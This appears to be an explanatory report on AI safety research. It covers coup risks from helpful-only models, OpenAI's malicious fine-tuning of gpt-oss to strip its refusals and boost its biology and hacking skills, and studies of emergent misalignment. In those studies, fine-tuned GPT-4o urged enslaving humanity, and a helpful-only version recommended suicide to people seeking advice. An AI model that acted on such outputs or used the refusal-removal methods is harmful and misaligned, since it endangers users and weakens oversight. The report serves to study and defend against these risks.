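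The most serious version of this worry concerns the people in charge. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, seize power. In the past, anyone who attempted this needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse, resign or warn somebody. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

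A model's refusals could replace part of this check, since a model that will not help plan a coup acts somewhat like an official who will not sign the order. A helpful-only model lacks these refusals and works equally well for anyone who uses it. Davidson and colleagues also worry about models with secret loyalties, which are trained to serve one person while appearing normal. A leader with private access to a helpful-only model would not need to train such a model.

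The argument requires three things to be true. The models must be good enough at the relevant work, which includes strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. A small group must have sole access to the best models for long enough to act. Control over software must also give that group control over armies and institutions, which is the most doubtful step for a company but less doubtful for a head of state. The UK institute's result is evidence only about cyberattack, and it concerns a simulated company rather than a defence ministry.

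Refusals may also fail to stop a determined leader. Much of the work of taking power looks like ordinary research, programming or public relations when split into small tasks, and a model that refuses to help with a coup may well do each of them. A leader could also order staff to make a new helpful-only model, but the staff would then know about it, and some might object. If the model already exists and the leader can use it unobserved, they have no chance to object.

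Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set rules against helping with coups and make their models follow them, and that independent groups test whether the models comply. They also want strong security against unauthorised access to models without guardrails, checks for secret loyalties, and more sharing of advanced capabilities so that no small group has them exclusively. Security and sharing can conflict for helpful-only models, because sharing such a model widely would prevent a monopoly but would also help everyone with a harmful purpose. It makes more sense to share the capable model with its refusals intact and let a few outside testers use the version without them.

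To prevent anyone inside the company from using the helpful-only model secretly, a developer could require a second person's approval for each use and keep records that no executive can delete. It could also remove refusals in only the field being tested, as OpenAI did with the biology variant that SecureBio tested. Someone measuring a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need it to plan cyberattacks as well.

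Some of the necessary monitoring already exists for other reasons. OpenAI says its precautions for GPT-6 Astra include universal monitoring of the model's full working record, with its chain of thought, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. These measures are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but a full record of the model's work would usually also show what an employee had asked for. Monitoring would give little protection against a chief executive who could switch it off or dismiss the people who read the records, so at least some of those people would have to answer to someone outside the company.

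## OpenAI's gpt-oss: estimating the harm if refusals are trained away

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor the model's users or withdraw the model after a mistake, and anyone with enough skill can train away the model's refusals. Before releasing two open-weight reasoning models, named gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers trained the refusals out of the model, trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared the result with models that people could already use.

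### What a refusal rate leaves out

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who carried out OpenAI's study, object that these rates apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. But by 2025, people who knew nothing about training could download "uncensored" versions of many open models that somebody else had already altered.

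gpt-oss refused fairly well as released. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, as it had o1 and o3, and it resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI still had reservations shortly before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

### The assumed attacker

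Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $4 million, within a seven-figure budget.

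The researchers began with the anti-refusal training described earlier, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero and left general ability intact. OpenAI had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of its other recent models. An attacker might go further, so they then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and most attackers probably don't have one as good. OpenAI published only a general description of the training and did not release the altered models.

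OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. High is one level below "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, but had judged o3 to be below that level.

### Results in biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, to answer specialist questions, and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They then tested it on four sets of questions. Most of the questions were harmless, and tested only indirectly for the skills a weapon-maker would need.

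| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after the training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, and about level with three open rivals |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, and slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3, and above the open rivals |
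| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |

The other three open models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, though often by a small margin, and it scored below o3 on every test except the multiple-choice one. When OpenAI later tested the final version of gpt-oss instead of the slightly earlier copy used in the study, o3 scored higher on the multiple-choice questions too.

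The original model refused often only on the test that required long written answers, where it scored zero. Removing the refusals therefore greatly raised its score on that test, which asked about threats directly, but made little difference on the tests that used harmless stand-ins. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and web browsing.

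SecureBio ran four further tests, on work with dangerous pathogens, general molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that also included longer design tasks and manual attempts to misuse the model, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

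The researchers also had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the scores. Repeated sampling can remove occasional mistakes, but it won't help much when most of the copies lack the same knowledge.

### Results in hacking

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level exercises for testing. After training, the model's score on these was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance, and still below o3's. On five simulated networks, where the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

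Anti-refusal training could not help here, because the original gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber tests. Browsing hardly helped either. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, and a little more training on hacking exercises didn't correct these habits.

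An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's results:

share of exercises solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. A hypothetical model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve 72% of exercises within 12 attempts if the attempts were independent (α = 1), but only 31% if α were 0.5. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

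### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously trained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The two conclusions rest on different arguments, and the first could be true even if the second were false.

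*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as the difference from some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models of an earlier year, or what competitors now offer. Marginal risk is easier to measure because evaluators can give two models the same test, while catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood with much confidence.

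The claim that gpt-oss fell below High is about its absolute ability, while the comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is about marginal risk. If an attacker can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm and denies it to researchers, hospitals and small companies. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little once the weights were public. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability, and they reported that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

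The marginal argument is sound for one release but can fail over many. Suppose every new open model scores four points higher than the best existing one on SecureBio's tests. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after five releases the best open model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical without any one release standing out. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect.

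The case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger during OpenAI's study because other companies released more capable models, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. At first, OpenAI and SecureBio compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI then found that they were competitive with the maliciously trained gpt-oss.

Keeping a fixed baseline is one way to notice this kind of drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. The 2023 baseline would show the whole accumulated rise in risk, while a comparison with last month's best model shows only the latest increase, and developers could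 easily report both.

Marginal risk can also be a reason to weaken safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards and OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a competitor's model and safeguards well enough to apply such a rule. They also point out that attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. OpenAI did not need this exception for gpt-oss because it placed the model below High.

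### How well the comparison holds up

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the long written questions, but it did not train them further in biology and ran most of its own tests of them without browsing. Their scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them.

Because DeepSeek R1 did not receive the same training as gpt-oss, the comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. With that training, R1 would probably have scored higher, and the gap between the two models would have been smaller. The unequal treatment is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how dangerous open models were in general in August 2025, because the study tested the worst case for only one of them. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be easier than others to fine-tune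 or run, which the test scores would not show.

The estimate of absolute ability has the opposite problem, since anything the researchers failed to try makes gpt-oss look safer than it is. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools they built around the model were basic, and other researchers had got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. They also did not try training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. An attacker who finds a better method years later can still use it on the released weights.

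METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that the study also did not consider that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker who started from those weights would need much less skill and money than OpenAI had assumed.

The comparison models are now out of date. In 2025, no model could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without help. In 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack at least once (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The British and American agencies that tested K3 also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

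Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. NIST, the US standards institute, scored K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which Anthropic also used to test Mythos 5.1. GLM-5.2, previously the open model most capable of cyberattacks, scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks but that closed models are still clearly more reliable on the hardest ones.

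None of this makes OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025 wrong. It was a modest model by later standards, and newer open models have probably made it less attractive to attackers. But a developer can't reuse the result for a new model, whose absolute ability may be far higher even if its margin over competitors is just as small. The method is still recommended. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It says the tests should also cover other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another model and editing its weights directly.

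### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft describing experiments on o4-mini and questioned the researchers. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

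METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other. For example, OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' ability and added training on errors in laboratory procedures. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly and reported results for a version with only anti-refusal training.

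OpenAI did less about the recommendations that METR considered less urgent. METR had proposed six additional tests or checks, including the urgent one on ProtocolQA, and counted two as done. METR's table lists OpenAI as having acted on eight of its 17 recommendations. METR's text gives OpenAI's own count as nine, perhaps because OpenAI included the one it had only partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations. It declined to run all its tests with a more elaborate setup, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little further gain.

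OpenAI partly addressed the most important recommendation, in which METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and has internal thresholds for biology, set in advance. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had recorded them.

Without the thresholds, the test scores are hard to interpret. On the multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, every model beat the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Whether the models had "reached expert level" on this test therefore depends on the baseline. METR observed that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The classification of o3, and of gpt-oss by comparison with it, may therefore have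 depended heavily on one test. OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench gives the classification some support, because o3 scored below the experts there too.

METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI ran the experiments competently and corrected some errors. It can't confirm that gpt-oss was below High, because METR never learned the thresholds for High. OpenAI could have published the thresholds with little risk, since stating that a model must beat a certain expert score on a certain test would not help anyone build a weapon.

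### Removing dangerous material before training

If anyone can train refusals away, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. An attacker would then need data and expertise, as well as computing power, to train the missing material into the model. But legitimate users would also lose access to that knowledge, whereas a developer who relies on refusals can make exceptions for people such as vetted virologists.

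OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by filtering out some harmful text before pre-training, especially on biological weapons, and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training, and it did about as well as gpt-oss on biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

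The experiment is weak evidence that filtering doesn't work, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. A model may learn most of what is in a set of textbooks from half the copies, especially if the same facts also appear elsewhere. The two models may also have differed in ways that hid an effect. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues more optimistically that filtering pre-training data can build safeguards that resist tampering. Wallace and colleagues saw a small consolation in their own result, since it suggests that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on the missing biology text might not gain much quickly either.

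Filtering training data also protects less when a model can search the web, because a model that reads and reasons well can look up facts that its developer left out. Browsing was one of the main reasons the trained gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering should work better for skills that take long practice than for facts published online.

Moonshot tested a different kind of removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from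 both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then used an internal test to compare versions trained with and without the material. The model had to write working attacks for recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
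| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the new training would have raised the score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the released model still scored 48 points above. Much of a model's skill at attacking software probably comes from ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer could remove more of the ability to attack software only by making the model worse at the work most customers buy it for.

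The comparison also covers only the released model, and an attacker with the weights could add security exercises back. Moonshot removed the material from the later stages of training, so the attacker would not have to repeat pre-training. The version trained with that material started from the same base and reached 90.5%, so the base is capable of that score. Reaching it might still take more computing power than most attackers have, since Moonshot's reinforcement learning covered hundreds of kinds of task. Malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used would show how much of the 9.5 points an attacker could recover, and how much computing power that would take.

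Moonshot defended the release with an argument about marginal risk. As Maier summarises it, the company does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But closed models are a poor baseline, because their developers can block requests and suspend accounts, so the public can't freely use all of their hacking ability. OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models was more relevant to the decision to release. Moonshot could make the same comparison with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored almost five points higher than K3.1 Pro, though both scored far higher than Kimi K3 had a few months earlier.

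## GPT-4o helpful-only: how narrow training changes behaviour broadly

OpenAI studied how much dangerous help gpt-oss could give without its refusals. Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats people who have asked for nothing harmful. In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it hostile in unrelated conversations. OpenAI then repeated the experiment on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o to see whether safety training affected the result. Safety training made almost no difference in supervised fine-tuning, but the helpful-only model had a separate problem even before it was trained on bad data.

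### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues released their study in February 2025, and Nature published it in January 2026. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, they cleaned the data by deleting all comments from the code, searching for words connected with security and inspecting variable names. The word "payload" remained five times, in ordinary function calls. After this cleaning, the model could hardly have learned a menacing tone from the vocabulary.

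After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice.

The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the behaviour appears. Betley and colleagues told a referee that they wanted to show that the effect exists, and that the exact rate mattered little to them because it varies with the model and the questions.

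They also trained comparison models on other data to find out what causes it.

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, answered with insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| Coding requests, answered with secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a harmless reason, such as a security class | None |
| Number sequences with sinister associations | Broad misalignment |
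| Number sequences without them | None |
| Harmful requests, answered with compliance | Fewer refusals, but very different behaviour from the insecure-code model |

A model trained on the same insecure code did not turn hostile when the users in the training data had asked for it. One referee took this as evidence that training strengthens whatever motive would have produced the answer, which is malicious for a programmer who slips a flaw into a customer's program but not for a teacher who shows one to a class. Another referee preferred a simpler explanation that also fits the result, in which the harmless setting gave the model a strong cue to behave normally.

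The model trained to comply with harmful requests is the closest of these to a helpful-only model. The second referee argued that the finding was unsurprising because earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, so a narrow dataset could easily remove it everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, while their model misbehaved in response to harmless ones. They had also seen the effect in a base model, which has had no training in refusal. That test was rather artificial, since the model had to fill in a web page template, but some completions suggested that a bored reader hurt themselves.

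### OpenAI's helpful-only model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025) reported a larger set of experiments at OpenAI. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned models on one set of answers at a time and tested them with 44 prompts from the earlier study. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count by itself.

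Training on bad advice had a stronger effect than training on insecure code. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The grading may partly explain this difference, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader put in a separate category.

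OpenAI made the helpful-only GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then using a reward model to train it to answer every request. This combines the two ways to make a helpful-only model, which are leaving out safety training and rewarding compliance.

Before any further fine-tuning, this model scored 7% on the misalignment test. In about half of the bad answers, a user had asked how to handle a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. Most of the others were insults that nobody had requested or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. On the remaining prompts the model behaved normally. OpenAI had been using it for internal tests without knowing about any of this. (The public GPT-4o had its own trouble that spring, when an update made it sycophantic.)

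The bad answers closely resemble what OpenAI had trained the model to provide on request, which included cruel insults and instructions for self-harm and other dangerous acts. Some of this apparently carried over into conversations where the user wanted ordinary help, which Wang and colleagues consider a likely side effect of the helpful-only training. A model that gives such an answer to someone asking how to cope with a bad week is failing to help, which is all it was supposed to do.

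Further training on some harmless-looking datasets, including human-written code and answers to questions, raised the share of bad answers to as much as three times its starting level, or roughly one in five. Synthetic examples of cheating on programming tests had a similar effect. The additional bad answers were mostly of the kinds the model already gave. Training on correct advice written by GPT-4o left the share about the same or lowered it.

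This result is surprising because the human answers were good. Wang and colleagues noticed that human-written data also tended to make models incoherent. After such training, the safety-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it had become quite incoherent, but the helpful-only model gave them while still coherent. Misalignment and incoherence both decreased when GPT-4o first reworded the human answers slightly, often almost imperceptibly. One possible cause is therefore that the human text, regardless of its content, was unlike anything the model would have written itself.

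By contrast, training on bad advice or insecure code produced broad misalignment in both versions of GPT-4o, to a similar degree and in nearly the same pattern.

### What safety training protects against

With supervised fine-tuning, it is fairly clear that safety training neither caused nor prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, since the version without safety training was just as susceptible. A company that fine-tunes a well-behaved assistant on faulty data cannot count on the assistant's refusals to limit the damage.

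Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues took the reasoning model o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it, and rewarded both for wrong answers about health, law and cars, and for insecure code. Both versions became misaligned, but the helpful-only one did so substantially more. (It still refused requests in some areas, so a version with no refusals at all might have differed even more.)

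The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more when it learns from its own answers. As with Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes, so there is little malicious text to reward if the starting model is an assistant that almost never writes any.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found more evidence of this buffer in 11 small open chat models. They rewarded the models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that a harmful plan was a good idea. Learning from their own answers gave the models some protection, which other kinds of training bypassed. But the effect of a model's size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1) but more when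 giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81).

Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether harmless data would worsen other models' behaviour the way it worsened that of the helpful-only GPT-4o. Testing a single model also can't show which part of its training produced the 7%. A helpful-only model made only by leaving out safety data, like Anthropic's in 2022, might never recommend suicide to someone who asked for advice, because nobody would have rewarded it for discussing methods. To find out, a developer would have to make several helpful-only models from one base model in different ways and ask them all the same harmless questions.

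### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. A model's activations mix many concepts together, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

First they measured how active each feature was on the 44 test prompts, before and after training on bad advice. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A feature might rise merely as a by-product, however, so the researchers then used steering vectors to change the features directly and watched what happened to the answers:

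steered activations = original activations + strength × the feature's direction

The researchers added each feature to the original GPT-4o to see whether it became malicious, and subtracted it from a misaligned model to see whether it recovered. A strong enough change in either direction makes any model's answers incoherent, so they adjusted the strength for each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Ten features strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour.

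The strongest of these features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on web text that quotes morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without limits. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. The change in the toxic persona feature alone distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every well-behaved one. Another hint came from a reasoning model, the helpful-only o3-mini, which, after training on wrong answers, sometimes wrote in its notes that it was taking on a "bad boy persona".

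The proposed explanation is that a model learns during pre-training to imitate all sorts of people, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens anything that makes bad advice more likely. That includes imitating a character who would give such advice, so the model also picks up the character's other habits. This would explain why the two versions of GPT-4o reacted so similarly, since both learned their characters in the same pre-training. Marks and colleagues later built a general account of assistants on the same idea.

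OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Many of the important features are active on explanations, practical advice and answers to questions. The feature that fell furthest is especially active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and seems to correspond to ChatGPT's usual manner. Restoring it at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations brought misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models.

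In the reverse test, turning down many of these features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious, whereas turning up the toxic persona made it much more so. OpenAI therefore describes the bad-persona features as driving misalignment and the helpful-assistant features as protecting against it.

Steering is good evidence that these features can change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning acts mainly through them, because steering at one layer may reproduce an effect that fine-tuning causes in another way. The researchers also knew in advance what behaviour they were looking for, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown fault would be harder.

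The features may still be useful as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, mild misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

### Doubts about the explanation and the cure

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona account. It reports that a question's closeness to the training examples in the base model's internal representation largely predicts whether it will draw a malicious answer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. The paper also finds no general misalignment direction that carries over from one misaligned model to another. However, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work from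 the same year in which different fine-tuned models converged on a shared representation.

OpenAI's features worked on many versions of GPT-4o, but these are all one model with one set of features, so the two sides may partly be describing different things. Distance predicts where the bad answers will appear, but it explains less well why training on wrong advice about cars should lead a model to recommend bank robbery at all.

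The frequency of the effect also depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only the two largest chat models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Bad advice has a stronger effect, and other researchers have used it to produce misalignment rates of up to 40% in much smaller models.

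Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early takes few resources and needs no access to a model's features. But it requires developers to test for misalignment during training, and those who believe their data is harmless may not think to do so.

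Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that such repairs can hide the problem. After several common remedies, including later training on good data, models answered the usual test questions normally but misbehaved again when the prompt contained cues from the training that had made them misaligned. A low score on 44 general questions is therefore poor evidence that a repaired model is safe in the setting where it became misaligned.

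### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Most companies that fine-tune a model have no insecure code or bad advice in their data, but even harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether this depends on the training method. They fine-tuned small open models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives, which are the formulas that training tries to optimise. Two were ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3. A third added a KL penalty for straying from the original model. A fourth, ORPO, combined supervised fine-tuning with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. The other two added labels or instructions to the training prompts. One of these, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to misbehave so that the model connects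 bad behaviour with being asked for it, much as in Betley and colleagues' control with the security class.

With up to 50,000 tokens of training data, the choice of training method made little difference to how well the models resisted jailbreaks. With 200,000 or more, the methods differed more. On school mathematics, models trained with ORPO had a jailbreak success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while models trained with inoculation prompting had a jailbreak success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. The researchers also gave the models personality questions about traits such as manipulativeness and callousness. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change, while supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and inoculation prompting made models endorse such traits more.

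The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed than this suggests. Averaged over all amounts of data, the KL penalty had the highest jailbreak success rate on mathematics, at 11.5% compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On the other three subjects, all six methods were within two percentage points of each other. ORPO also had unsafe answers to learn from, unlike supervised fine-tuning. A developer could reasonably conclude that the choice of method matters in long training runs, but not that any one method is safest.

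Ordinary training can also weaken values that a model learned earlier. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and answering questions, and another on 5,000 coding examples. A language model then graded the models' answers to 30 English questions by how much consideration the answers showed for animals.

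| Model | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 60.2% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% |
| After coding training | 65.2% |

One question came from a farmer who was thinking of culling wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model listed permits and costs. The coding-trained model also presented culling as an effective option, but mentioned the ethical problems and two alternatives, fertility control and rehoming.

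The rise after coding training could be chance, but the fall after helpfulness training is too large to be. It is less certain that the helpfulness-trained model lost compassion in particular. Its score on control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%, so it may simply have become a worse model. The helpfulness dataset is known for typos and poor answers. With different datasets and reinforcement learning, the helpfulness-trained model again did worse, at 15.4% against 30.3%, though here coding training also lowered the score a lot.

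*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that training on documents about animal welfare made a model more compassionate towards people as well, and that this effect survived later training to follow instructions. Helpfulness training evidently doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. But a helpful-only model gets a great deal of helpfulness training and none of the harmlessness data that might counteract the loss, so a developer has reason to check it for other changes besides missing refusals.

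### Training on good behaviour

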